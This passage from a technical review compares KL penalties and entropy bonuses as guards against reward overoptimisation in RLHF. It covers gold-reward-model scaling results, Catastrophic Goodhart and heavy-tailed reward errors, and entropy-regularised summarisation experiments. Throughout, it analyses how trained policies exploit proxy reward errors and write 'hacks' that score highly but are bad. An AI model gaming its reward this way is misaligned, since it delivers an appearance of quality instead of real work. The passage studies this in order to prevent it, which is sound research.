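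At a weight of 0.2, the error is far outside both sets, so neither original guarantee applies. The entropy-regularised policy has collapsed onto the hacks, but the KL-regularised policy still has a true reward of 1.95, well above its corrected floor of 0.75. The guarantee is therefore sufficient but not necessary for a good policy.

The inequality holds for any $\alpha$, whatever coefficient training used, so a different $\alpha$ can give a higher floor for the same KL-regularised policy. The policy has a proxy reward of 2.05 and is 0.32 nats from the reference policy. At $\alpha = 0.4$, the inequality limits the average error to about 0.14 points, so the true reward must be at least 1.91. This floor is so high because the policy is close to the reference policy.

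### Why the uniform base gives a weak guarantee for language

If the overrated responses have a total base probability of $p$, errors of up to about $\alpha\log(1/p)$ points barely lower the floor, and each point of error beyond that threshold lowers it by about one point. The corrections in the table follow this pattern. At a weight of 0.2, the threshold is 2.8 points for the KL penalty and 2.3 for the entropy bonus, so the four-point error exceeds both.

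The allowance is much larger for real text, because a uniform base gives any particular string almost no probability. With a vocabulary of 150,000 and responses of 53 tokens, $\log N$ is about 632 nats, so an entropy bonus with $\alpha = 1$ could in theory cover an error of more than 600 points on a single string.

But this guarantee is weak. The floor is the proxy reward minus $\alpha$ times the policy's distance from uniform, and any policy that writes coherent text is very far from uniform. For example, a policy with an entropy of 1 nat per token, or 53 nats per response, is 579 nats from the uniform distribution. To cover an error of $d$ points on one string, $\alpha$ has to be about $d/632$, which puts the floor at the proxy reward minus $0.92d$. An error of $d$ points already implies that the true reward is at least the proxy reward minus $d$, so the entropy guarantee improves on that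 bound by only 8%. The improvement is even smaller if there are many such strings.

The reference policy is a much better base than the uniform distribution. Suppose a policy is 5 nats from the reference policy, which writes hacks one time in a million. The same calculation, with the best choice of $\alpha$, gives a floor of the proxy reward minus about $0.41d$. The floor is this high because the policy is close to the base while the hacks are far from it, and both conditions can't hold for ordinary prose when the base is uniform.

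The KL penalty also guards against a more realistic set of reward errors. Under an entropy bonus, where the base is uniform, overrating a fluent summary counts as much toward the adversary's limit as overrating a random string by the same amount. Under a KL penalty, where the base is the reference policy, a large error counts little toward the limit only if it falls on text that the reference policy rarely writes, which is also where reward models are least reliable.

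The KL penalty's advantage depends on hacks being rare under the reference policy. If the reference policy already pads 10% of its summaries, a KL penalty with $\beta = 0.2$ protects against a bias towards padding of less than half a point. The guarantee also requires large errors to be sufficiently rare under the reference policy, and heavy-tailed errors violate this condition.

### Exploration, smoother optimisation and variety

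Çağatan and Akgün list robustness among the usual arguments for an entropy bonus, along with better exploration and smoother optimisation. Experiments support the last two, but in tasks where the reward was correct.

*Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization* (Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues, 2018) separated the two effects using a five-by-five grid. The agent started in one corner, and two other corners held rewards, one better than the other. The researchers calculated the gradient exactly, so sampling noise could not affect training. About 25% of randomly initialised policies still ended at the worse reward, but none did with an entropy bonus that shrank during training.

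They then varied the policy's parameters and measured how performance changed. The policy that went to the worse corner was on a flat region, and a valley of poor policies separated it from the better one. Adding the bonus and making the policy more random opened a path between the two. In simulated robot tasks, more random policies also made the objective smoother and allowed larger learning steps, but only in some environments.

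These benefits can be harmful when the reward model is faulty, because better exploration helps the policy maximise whatever reward it receives, including reward given by mistake. In the grid, the policy needed help to leave a mediocre solution for a better one. In the worked example, the hacks have a higher proxy reward than the good responses, so a method that is better at escaping mediocre solutions will also leave the good responses and find the hacks sooner.

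The argument from variety is more promising. Eysenbach and Levine trained a simulated robot arm to push a puck to a goal. The policy from standard training always used the same route, while SAC learned many. When the researchers put an obstacle in the way, the standard policy almost always hit it, but the SAC policy often went around it. In another task, inserting a peg into a hole, both methods still worked when the hole moved slightly, but only SAC succeeded when the researchers moved it by 1.5 or 2 centimetres in the most harmful direction.

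In RLHF, variety could similarly stop a policy from always producing the same exploit. Suppose that 1,000 good responses each score 2 points and a single hack scores 2.5. With no regulariser, a fully trained policy would always write the hack. With an entropy bonus of $\alpha = 0.2$, it would write the hack only 1.2% of the time, ignoring nonsense responses. The theorem's protection is strongest in cases like this, where the error is small and affects only one response, and there are many good alternatives.

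But the bonus spreads probability over any responses that score well, including bad ones. In the worked example at $\alpha = 0.2$, the policy divides almost all its probability evenly among the ten hacks. The robot's alternative routes helped because they all led to the real goal.

### When entropy misleads optimisation

Entropy can also hurt when the reward is correct. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) studied control tasks that need precise actions at critical moments.

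Their first example is a small one with two decisions, each a number between −1 and 1. A negative first choice leads to a good state and a positive one to a bad state. In the good state, a second choice between −0.1 and 0.1 earns 1 point, and any other choice loses 20. In the bad state, every choice loses 1 point. The best plan is to enter the good state and then choose a number between −0.1 and 0.1.

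With $\alpha = 1$, maximum entropy RL assigns a higher value to the bad state (−0.304) than to the good one (−0.603), because the value includes future entropy as well as future reward. All actions are equally acceptable in the bad state, so a policy can collect a large entropy bonus there. In the good state, only a tenth of the action range is safe. SAC learned to enter the bad state, while PPO without an entropy bonus learned the right plan. The same mechanism operates in the worked example, where a million worthless responses outweighed ten good ones.

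Zhang and colleagues also prove that this can happen in any task with continuous actions. Adding suitable intermediate states can make the best maximum entropy policy as bad as the worst policy in the original task, without changing which policy earns the most reward. The failure remains after training converges, so more exploration would not fix it.

They then compared SAC with PPO in six simulated environments, using five random seeds for each.

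| Environment | Task | Better algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | Follow a path at high speed | PPO |
| Quadrotor | Follow a path by setting four rotor speeds | PPO |
| Opencat | Walk with a four-legged robot | PPO |
| Acrobot | Swing up and balance a two-part arm | SAC |
| Obstacle2D | Get around a wall to reach a goal | SAC |
| Hopper | Hop forward on one leg | SAC |

The environments where SAC did better support the exploration argument. In Obstacle2D, for instance, PPO got stuck in front of the wall because moving towards it brought an immediate reward.

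To find out why SAC failed elsewhere, the researchers trained two value estimates on the same data, one with future entropy and one without. At a moment when the vehicle was about to leave its path, the estimate without entropy was higher for a small range of actions that steered the vehicle back. PPO had learned to act within that range. The estimate with entropy was higher for continuing off the path, where the policy could act more randomly.

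SAC and PPO differ in many ways besides entropy, so the comparison alone cannot prove that entropy was the cause. More direct evidence comes from a modified version of SAC that leaves out future entropy wherever the two value estimates disagree strongly. With this change, the average score rose from −475 to −248 in Quadrotor and from −2,004 to −1,250 in Vehicle, although the Vehicle improvement is less certain because scores there varied widely between runs. In Hopper, where entropy had helped, the score fell slightly, from 3,484 to 3,285.

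Tuning a single entropy coefficient automatically worked less well. It improved the Vehicle score to −1,552 but worsened the Quadrotor score to −667, and SAC still did not surpass PPO in the environments where it had performed poorly. A single coefficient raises or lowers the bonus everywhere, but these tasks need precision at some moments and tolerate randomness at others. Summaries are probably similar, since many wordings are acceptable for most of a sentence but only one or two tokens are right in the middle of a name or a date.

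## How far does a KL penalty prevent overoptimisation?

In the worked example, the KL penalty beat the entropy bonus because the reference policy almost never produced the hacks. The best value of $\beta$ was also easy to pick because the true rewards were known. The KL penalty has been less effective with trained reward models, and an entropy bonus only has to match its performance there.

### Measuring overoptimisation with a gold reward model

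Tracking the true reward through many training runs would take far too many human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from an earlier OpenAI project. They defined its score as the true, or "gold", reward. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring one as better. They then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. Finally, they trained a policy against one of the proxies with PPO, and scored its output with the gold model without using those scores in training.

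The gold reward rose and then fell as the proxy reward kept climbing. To describe the curve, the team measured distance as $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}$, set the gold reward of the initial policy to zero, and found that this formula fitted well:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}}\log d).$$

Here $\alpha_{\text{RL}}$ and $\beta_{\text{RL}}$ are fitted constants, unrelated to the coefficients of the two regularisers. The formula probably fails very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

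The gold reward peaks where its derivative is zero, at $d^* = e^{\alpha_{\text{RL}}/\beta_{\text{RL}} - 1}$, and its value there is $\beta_{\text{RL}}\,d^*$. The KL divergence at this peak is the KL budget. The gold reward returns to zero at $e\,d^*$. Because the KL divergence is the square of $d$, a run has lost everything it gained by the time it reaches $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times the KL budget.

The budget depended mainly on the reward model. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta_{\text{RL}}$ and nearly the same $\alpha_{\text{RL}}$, so their peaks were higher and occurred at a larger KL divergence. A policy with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion, but gained less because it started higher. The team compared only these two policy sizes.

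Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence is a poor way to compare the amount of optimisation between methods. Best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, has a KL divergence of only about 6 nats at $n = 1{,}000$. Reinforcement learning needed a far larger divergence to reach the same proxy reward. A policy can drift in ways that affect neither the proxy reward nor the true reward, and a small, targeted change can alter its behaviour a great deal. A KL budget measured for KL-penalised training may therefore not carry over to a run with an entropy bonus.

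The gold-model design captures the proxy's mistakes in predicting the labels, but not the difference between the labels and what people want.

### The penalty acted like early stopping

Those runs had no KL penalty. Gao and colleagues varied the strength of the penalty in a separate set of runs, with a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. A stronger penalty made the run settle at a smaller KL divergence, but did not increase the gold reward at a given divergence. An unpenalised run stopped at the same divergence had the same gold reward, so the penalty did not steer the policy towards better responses.

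The penalised runs earned more proxy reward at the same KL divergence, so the gap between proxy and gold reward was wider. The extra proxy reward follows from the objective, on which a policy with more proxy reward at the same KL divergence scores better. A fully trained KL-regularised policy therefore has the highest proxy reward of any policy at its KL divergence. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) points out that the penalised and early-stopped policies must therefore differ. In these experiments, the difference did not increase gold reward.

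Gao and colleagues warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. Their runs without a KL penalty were also somewhat restrained, because PPO discourages large steps, which slows the policy's movement away from its starting point. This indirect restraint seemed to lead to less overoptimisation than an explicit KL penalty, and they did not know why.

In theory, fully trained policies with different KL coefficients should lie on a single curve of true reward against KL divergence. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) writes both quantities as functions of the coefficient. Once the reward model and reference policy are fixed, nothing else varies, so changing the coefficient only moves the policy along that curve. The worked example has such a curve.

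| $\beta$ | KL divergence (nats) | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 1.97 | 1.97 |
| 0.35 | 0.10 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.32 | 2.05 | 1.95 |
| 0.15 | 5.0 | 2.81 | 1.19 |
| 0.1 | 13.8 | 4.00 | 0.004 |

The true reward rises and then falls, as it did in Gao and colleagues' runs, and the fall is abrupt. Lowering $\beta$ by a quarter, from 0.2 to 0.15, increases the policy's KL divergence from 0.32 to 5.0 nats and reduces its true reward by more than a third.

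In real runs, the training method can still shift the curve, as reference resets did. But given the early-stopping result, an unregularised run stopped at the best moment is a useful baseline for any regulariser.

### Close to the reference policy is not the same as close to the data

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, repeated the gold-model design with newer models. Their gold model had 8 billion parameters, their proxies had between 774 million and 2.7 billion, and the policy was Alpaca-7B. They tried KL penalties of several strengths, and the gold reward rose consistently only while the policy stayed near its starting point.

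To find out why, they trained the proxy to predict the next token in its own training data as well as the reward. They called a response "unsupported" if it contained a token that this prediction ruled out. They then paired responses from the RL runs with responses from the initial model and checked whether the proxy and the gold model preferred the same one. The two models agreed on 75.91% of the supported pairs, about as often as on ordinary test data, but on only 58.10% of the unsupported pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Unsupported responses also became more common as training went on.

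A KL penalty depends on distance from the reference policy, whereas the proxy is reliable near its own training data. Answers close to the reference policy are also close to that data at the start of training, but this overlap shrinks as the policy moves away. A strong penalty therefore keeps the policy from good answers that the proxy could have scored correctly, while a weak one lets it reach answers that the proxy can barely score with any accuracy.

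### How much distance the preference data can support

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons led to better gold rewards, but they could not find a clean law for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simple model. Each possible response has an independent true reward, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A prompt makes a fraction $p$ of the responses relevant. The developer has $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$ nats. The average gain in true reward, $\Delta$, then satisfies

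$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

The proof combines two limits, one of which comes from the policy's KL distance from the reference. If rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, a policy $K$ nats from the reference can gain at most $K/t + t\sigma^2/2$ for any $t > 0$. Choosing the best $t$ gives a limit of $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

The other limit comes from the data. A dataset of $M$ comparisons contains at most $2M$ responses. About $2pM$ of these are relevant to a given prompt, and the data contain no information about the rest. The best of $2pM$ normal draws exceeds the average by at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(2pM)}$. Aouad and colleagues also construct a dataset and a policy that come within a constant factor of the combined bound.

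The two limits meet when $K$ is roughly $\log(pM)$. Beyond that point, moving further from the reference policy cannot increase the true reward, however well the developer uses the data. Collecting ten times as many comparisons raises this value of $K$ by only about 2.3 nats. The bound does not by itself predict that the true reward will decline. In the model, a policy that makes the best use of the comparisons stops improving. For the true reward to fall, the proxy must score worse responses above better ones.

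The experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons ($M$). For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in $M$. A curve in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than for the square root for this proxy. When noise reversed about a third of the labels, the square-root curve still explained about 95% to 96% of the variation for the two smaller proxies.

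For each of 128 test prompts, the team sampled 8,192 responses from the reference policy instead of training a new one. They then either picked the best of $N$ or reweighted the responses by $e^{r/\beta}$, which approximates the exact KL-regularised solution. Reweighting 8,192 samples can move a policy at most $\log 8{,}192 \approx 9$ nats from the reference and cannot produce a response outside the sample. Reinforcement learning has neither limit, so the results are good evidence about an ideal KL penalty but weaker evidence about online training with one. They still suggest that a coefficient tuned on one preference dataset may be wrong for a larger or smaller one.

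### Can a conservative start make hacking worse?

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that a model trained cautiously offline is an unsafe starting point for online training, even though it has stayed close to its reference policy. They trained Qwen3-14B with DPO, the offline method behind the derivation of the KL formula. DPO's coefficient $\beta$ also sets how strongly the model stays near its reference, and they used values of 0.310, 1.000 and 2.379. They then trained each of the three models online against the average score of three small reward models, with its DPO-trained version as the new reference policy. The true reward was accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

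To measure reward hacking, the team divided each reward, proxy and true, by the size of its starting value, subtracted the scaled true reward from the scaled proxy reward, and added up the positive differences over each run. The totals were 31.1, 43.0 and 145.8, and the highest came from the run that followed the most cautious offline training.

Sahoo and colleagues attribute this to a loss of entropy. A high $\beta$, they argue, restricts the policy to a narrow set of responses on which the reward models disagree, and online training exploits the disagreement. If that were right, it would support entropy regularisation, because the KL penalty would be causing the harm by making responses less varied.

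The paper's measurements barely support this explanation. The three models had almost the same entropy before online training, about 0.81 to 0.82, and the most conservative one gained a little during training. Disagreement among the reward models did rise with $\beta$, from 1.80 to 2.09, but loss of entropy can hardly explain that. The mathematical argument also fails. One proposition states that entropy falls as $\beta$ rises, but its proof in the appendix concludes that entropy rises. The expression in that proof is actually the negative KL divergence from the reference policy, so the proof shows only that a larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the reference.

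The damage totals are also fragile, because dividing by a starting reward near zero can produce enormous numbers. In the low-$\beta$ run, the rescaled proxy reward minus the rescaled true reward was negative for most of training and reached about −3 million. By the paper's definition, a negative difference is not a sign of hacking, and the totals leave these stretches out. The strength of the online penalty also changed with $\beta$, so the runs differed in more than their starting points. With only three values, a perfect increasing order would occur by chance one time in six.

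The result is too weak to show that KL penalties cause hacking. The worry is still reasonable, because a reward model is not guaranteed to be accurate near whichever policy is used as the reference.

### Catastrophic Goodhart

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that more proxy reward does not always require more distance from the reference policy, although it did in the examples so far. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They write the proxy reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true reward and $X$ is the error, and study how these quantities vary across responses from the reference policy.

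The outcome depends on how quickly extreme values become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding $x$ eventually shrinks more slowly than $e^{-tx}$ for every positive $t$, and light-tailed otherwise. Normal distributions are light-tailed, while city sizes and stock market losses are usually modelled as heavy-tailed.

If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, then for any target $M$ and any $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a policy with an average proxy reward above $M$ and a KL divergence from the reference policy below $\varepsilon$. If the heavy tail comes from the proxy's error and the true reward is light-tailed, the average true reward of such policies approaches a value no higher than the reference policy's as the KL divergence shrinks to zero.

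Overoptimisation does not occur if $V$ and $X$ are independent and light-tailed and $V$ has no upper limit, because the true reward of the best KL-regularised policy then grows without bound as $\beta$ approaches zero.

The proof for heavy tails constructs the policy directly. Choose a high threshold $t$, and raise the probability of all responses that score above it until they have a combined probability of $c/t$. These responses add at least $c$ to the average proxy reward, since each is worth more than $t$. If their original probability was $P(t)$, the KL cost is roughly

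$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{P(t)}.$$

With a heavy tail, $\log(1/P(t))$ grows more slowly than $t$, so the KL divergence needed for a given gain in proxy reward shrinks to zero as the threshold rises. The policy hacks less often, but each hack gets more proxy reward. The next table gives the KL divergence needed to gain at least 10 points of proxy reward this way, for a heavy tail with $P(t) = t^{-3}$ and a light tail with $P(t) = e^{-t}$.

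| Threshold $t$ | New chance of exceeding it | KL cost, heavy tail | KL cost, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 nats | 9.7 nats |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.0024 nats | 10.0 nats |

With the light tail, higher thresholds do not reduce the KL divergence needed, and gaining 10 points takes at least about 7.6 nats. A result about probability distributions also applies to language models here, because the reward depends only on the finished text and token probabilities can reproduce any distribution over texts.

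The robustness guarantee for the KL penalty also fails if the proxy's overestimates are heavy-tailed under the reference policy. The sum $S$ is then infinite for every $\beta$, so the guarantee no longer gives a lower bound on the true reward.

The theorem proves that these policies exist, but not that training will find them. A policy has to sample an extreme response before it can learn to repeat it. Kwa and colleagues think the danger is greater when developers hold the KL divergence at a fixed target, as Ziegler and colleagues did in some runs. Once a policy reaches the target, it can still gain proxy reward by making its hacks more extreme, and it may give up quality elsewhere to avoid exceeding the target.

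### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

A language model's reward cannot strictly be heavy-tailed, because there are finitely many responses up to a given maximum length. In practice, it matters whether scores look heavy-tailed over the range that training could reach.

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one, Starling, with 7 billion. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 short responses written by a Llama chat model. The small model's scores on random text and Starling's scores on the chat responses looked approximately normal, while Starling's scores on random text were ambiguous. The chat responses matter more because no developer would use a random policy as the reference.

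Sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so they also searched directly for token sequences with high Starling scores. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, and its log-probability under the Llama model was about −1,340. A policy that wrote it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of more than 13 nats from the reference and gain only about 0.02 points, whereas the hacks in the theorem gain a lot of reward with little divergence. Still, the search covered a tiny fraction of the possible sequences, and later reward models could behave differently.

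Zhu and colleagues describe one way extreme errors could arise. Suppose a dataset compares responses 1 and 2 a thousand times, but responses 1 and 3 only once. If response 1 is one point better than response 3, response 3 still wins their single comparison 27% of the time. When it does, the training loss keeps falling as the score of response 3 rises, with no upper limit. Stopping after one pass through the data limits the error, because a response that appears in one comparison receives only a small update.

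Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, deliberately made proxy rewards heavy-tailed by raising the size of each score to a power and keeping its sign. With a power of 8, a score of 3 becomes 6,561, but the ranking of responses stays the same. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with a KL coefficient of 1 and used a stronger reward model to provide the gold reward. With powers of 6, 8 and 10, the gold reward first rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from the reference. Divergences that penalise large probability ratios more heavily kept it much more stable. The experiment does not show how common heavy tails are, and the researchers describe ordinary open reward models as roughly light-tailed.

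If tails are usually light, Gao and colleagues' results need another explanation, since independent light-tailed errors should not cause a decline. Gao and colleagues make a similar point about noise. When the true reward and an independent error are both normally distributed, each extra point of proxy reward brings on average

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V) + \mathrm{Var}(X)}$$

points of true reward. Noise of this kind makes the gains smaller than the proxy suggests, but it never turns them into losses.

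Kwa and colleagues conclude that error and true reward are probably not independent. Responses that the proxy overrates tend to be bad. The worked example has the same dependence. Its largest error is only four points, so the tail is very light, but the error falls entirely on responses with a true reward of zero.

Dependence between the proxy's error and the true reward can do harm even when the proxy is right on average at every level of true reward. In an example adapted from a footnote in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, true rewards follow a standard normal distribution, and the proxy is exact except for responses with true rewards between −1 and 1, where it has normal errors with a standard deviation of 2. Very high proxy scores then come almost entirely from these middling responses when they have large positive errors. Selecting responses above a proxy threshold cannot raise the average true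 reward much above 1, however high the threshold. Testing for light tails is therefore not enough to show that a reward model is safe to optimise.

### What tuning the coefficient can achieve

A KL penalty is a useful safeguard when its coefficient is set well. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* searched for the best coefficient separately at three model sizes and concludes that the penalty then "works decently well", although reference resets sometimes did better. However, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found that beyond a certain strength the KL term dominates the later stages of training and limits the reward, and that training could collapse at a coefficient of 0.5.

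*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a "last-resort hedge", which limits the damage a faulty proxy can do but does not repair the proxy. The corrected reward, $r + \beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$, does not really repair the proxy either, because an excellent answer loses as many points as a hack that the reference policy is equally unlikely to write.

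The best KL coefficient therefore depends on where the proxy reward is wrong, which developers cannot learn from the proxy alone. To find the peak of the true reward, they need another measure of quality, such as fresh human ratings or a stronger judge. They could also use that measure to decide when to stop a run that has no penalty.

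## What happened when an entropy bonus replaced the KL penalty in online RLHF?

Çağatan and Akgün trained language models online with an entropy bonus in place of the KL penalty, and checked whether the models' summaries improved or only their scores did. They had shown that SimPO, an offline method that works well without a reference policy, corresponds to a maximum entropy objective, and they wanted to know whether that objective would also work online.

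The entropy bonus mostly did not prevent reward hacking. At every model size, some or all of the entropy runs overoptimised, and where training was stable, the bonus does not seem to have been the reason. But the bonus was several times weaker than the KL penalty it replaced, so the experiment provides less evidence about strong entropy bonuses than the headline result suggests.

### The experiment

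The policies were Pythia models, open language models built for research, with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. The task was Reddit summarisation, as in Stiennon and colleagues' work. Çağatan and Akgün took their protocol from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which had found overoptimisation in three offline methods at about the same three sizes. The training recipe came from *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024), an open reproduction of OpenAI's summarisation work.

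In the entropy runs, RLOO maximised this shaped reward:

$$r(x,y) - \frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi(y \mid x),$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the summary. The quantity $-\log\pi(y \mid x)/|y|$ is the average surprise per token, in nats. With a coefficient of 0.1, a summary whose tokens are one nat more surprising on average earns an extra 0.1 points. The team tried coefficients of 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5.

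The comparison runs used a KL penalty with $\beta = 0.05$ and a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ at all three sizes. The entropy runs used learning rates from $10^{-6}$ down to $5 \times 10^{-8}$. A lower learning rate makes each update move the model's parameters less.

Each run lasted about one pass through the data. GPT-4o-mini then judged the policy's summaries against the human-written ones to give a win rate. The policy generated its summaries with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token and so hides most of the random variation that a high-entropy policy would show in ordinary use. If a run loses under greedy decoding, training has therefore changed which tokens the policy ranks as most probable, not just made its output noisier.

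Including the controls, the study covers more than 40 training runs, with one random seed for each configuration.

### Results at each model size

| Model | Learning rate | Entropy bonus | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | $10^{-6}$ | Overoptimised at every coefficient | Stable |
| 1B | $10^{-7}$ | Stable, win rate about 50–55% | Not run |
| 2.8B | $10^{-6}$ | Overoptimised quickly, so left out of the full sweep | Stable |
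| 2.8B | $10^{-7}$ | Overoptimised at every coefficient | Not run |
| 2.8B | $5 \times 10^{-8}$ | Overoptimised at every coefficient | Not run |
| 6.9B | $10^{-6}$ | Overoptimised | Stable |
| 6.9B | $10^{-7}$ | Stable | Not run |

The fairest comparison is at $10^{-6}$, the only learning rate used with both regularisers. At that rate, the KL runs were stable and the entropy runs overoptimised at all three sizes. Changing the entropy coefficient by a factor of 50 did not change that outcome.

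With a tenth of the learning rate, the smallest model's win rate rose to about 50–55%, from 30–35% for the supervised model that training started from. The 6.9B model was also stable at this learning rate.

No 2.8B run with the entropy bonus beat its supervised baseline, even at a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-8}$, although the KL run at the same size improved its summaries at a learning rate 20 times higher. Making PPO's clipping range much narrower did not bring the 2.8B entropy runs above the baseline either.

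### The run with no bonus

Entropy regularisation probably contributed little to the 1B model's good results. Çağatan and Akgün also trained this model at $10^{-7}$ with the coefficient set to zero, which leaves no regulariser, and its win rate was about 50%. Plain reward maximisation therefore produced a gain of 15 to 20 points, and the entropy bonus added at most about five more. With one run per setting, a difference that small could easily be chance.

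Shen describes a similar pattern in mathematics training, where earlier work had found the same validation accuracy whatever the size of the entropy bonus.

The low learning rate is a better explanation for the stability. The runs used AdamW, whose step size depends mainly on the learning rate rather than the size of the gradient. Over the same number of steps, a run at $10^{-7}$ can move its parameters only about a tenth as far as one at $10^{-6}$. The low-rate runs may have ended before the true reward peaked. That would match Gao and colleagues' finding that stopping early gave as much gold reward as a KL penalty.

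The study has no KL runs at $10^{-7}$, so we can't tell whether an entropy-regularised policy at a low learning rate is better or worse than a KL-regularised one that has moved equally little. The study does show that the KL penalty tolerates higher learning rates than the entropy bonus, which is useful because a developer rarely knows in advance which learning rate is safe.

### Entropy rose in the runs that failed

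Çağatan and Akgün also recorded the size of the entropy bonus throughout training. It declined in stable runs, since a policy usually becomes more certain as it learns a task, but increased in overoptimised runs.

This is awkward for the idea that entropy protects against reward hacking. If it did, the runs that gained entropy should have been the safer ones. But there are at least three ways to produce the same pattern:

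- The bonus pushes entropy up, and the extra randomness leads the policy to exploits.
- The exploits come first, and they happen to be text with many interchangeable continuations, so entropy rises as a result.
- Large updates damage the policy, which both raises its entropy and moves it to text that the reward model overrates.

The results at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ count against the first explanation. If the bonus were causing the failures, a coefficient of 0.5 should do much more harm than one of 0.01, but both runs failed. The 1B model's results at the two learning rates favour the third explanation, since the coefficients were the same at both. The 2.8B runs fit it less well, because they failed even with very small steps.

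Çağatan and Akgün cite the control experiments by Zhang and colleagues as complementary. Those experiments show how entropy can lower the reward that training maximises, but in reward hacking that reward goes up, so the experiments don't settle the matter.

*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* became more cautious about causation between versions. An earlier version said that the link between entropy and overoptimisation "amplifies the issue rather than preventing it", which reads as a claim that entropy makes hacking worse. The revised version calls the link "a correlational claim", and its abstract says only that entropy correlates with the onset of overoptimisation. The introduction still suggests that the bonus may make reward hacking worse in some cases, but the data support only the correlation.

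### Penalising entropy instead

A correlation becomes more convincing if changing one quantity changes the other. Çağatan and Akgün came close to testing this by reversing the sign of the entropy term:

$$r(x,y) + \frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi(y \mid x).$$

This reward penalises the policy for surprising text. If high entropy causes hacking, penalising entropy should reduce hacking. The runs used the same six coefficients and otherwise identical settings.

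With the 1B model at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, where every entropy bonus had failed, coefficients of 0.05 and 0.1 gave stable training. The run at 0.05 had a win rate competitive with that of the KL penalty. A coefficient of 0.01 constrained the policy too little, and at 0.2 or above the policy barely improved.

With the 2.8B model, no coefficient gave a stable improvement at either $10^{-7}$ or $5 \times 10^{-8}$. The smallest coefficient stalled learning and coefficients of 0.1 and above led to overoptimisation, which is the reverse of the pattern at 1B. If low entropy kept a policy safe, the stronger penalties should have been safer.

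There is a mathematical reason to doubt that an entropy penalty reliably prevents reward hacking. The average proxy reward is linear in the policy's probabilities, and the penalty adds a convex function to it. The sum is convex, so it has its maximum at a corner of the set of probability distributions, where the policy always writes the same response. The penalty is zero at every corner, so the best corner is the response with the highest proxy reward. A fully trained policy would therefore write the top-scoring hack every time, just as it would with no regulariser. The penalty can only help during training, for instance by favouring what the policy already tends to write and so slowing its change.

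That possibility weakens the 1B result as evidence about entropy. A lower learning rate also makes the policy change more slowly, and it stabilised the 1B model too, so we cannot tell from the control whether less entropy or slower change prevents hacking.

The effect is also surprisingly large for such a small change in reward. If one of two summaries of the same post is less probable by half a nat per token, then at a coefficient of 0.05 the bonus favours that summary by 0.025 points and the penalty disfavours it by 0.025. That 0.05-point change in the gap between the summaries supposedly separated a collapsed run from one that matched the KL penalty. By comparison, reward model scores in Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues' reproduction had a standard deviation of 1.4 to 1.9 points. Small pressures can add up over many updates, especially when all the summaries of a post score about the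 same, but a result like this needs several seeds before it can be relied on much.

### The two terms were not equally strong

The study divided the entropy term by the length of the summary but did not divide the KL term. The entropy bonus was therefore weaker relative to the KL penalty than their coefficients suggest (up to 0.5 for entropy and 0.05 for KL), and it may have been too weak to show an effect.

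We can compare the KL penalty and the entropy bonus by how many points of proxy reward one nat of a response's total log-probability equals under each. Under the KL penalty it always equals 0.05 points. Under the entropy bonus it equals $\beta/|y|$ points, which falls as the summary gets longer. The table works this out for 53 tokens, the longest summary the policy could write, and for 32 tokens, the median length of the preferred summaries in the comparison data.

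| Term and coefficient | Points per nat, 32 tokens | Points per nat, 53 tokens |
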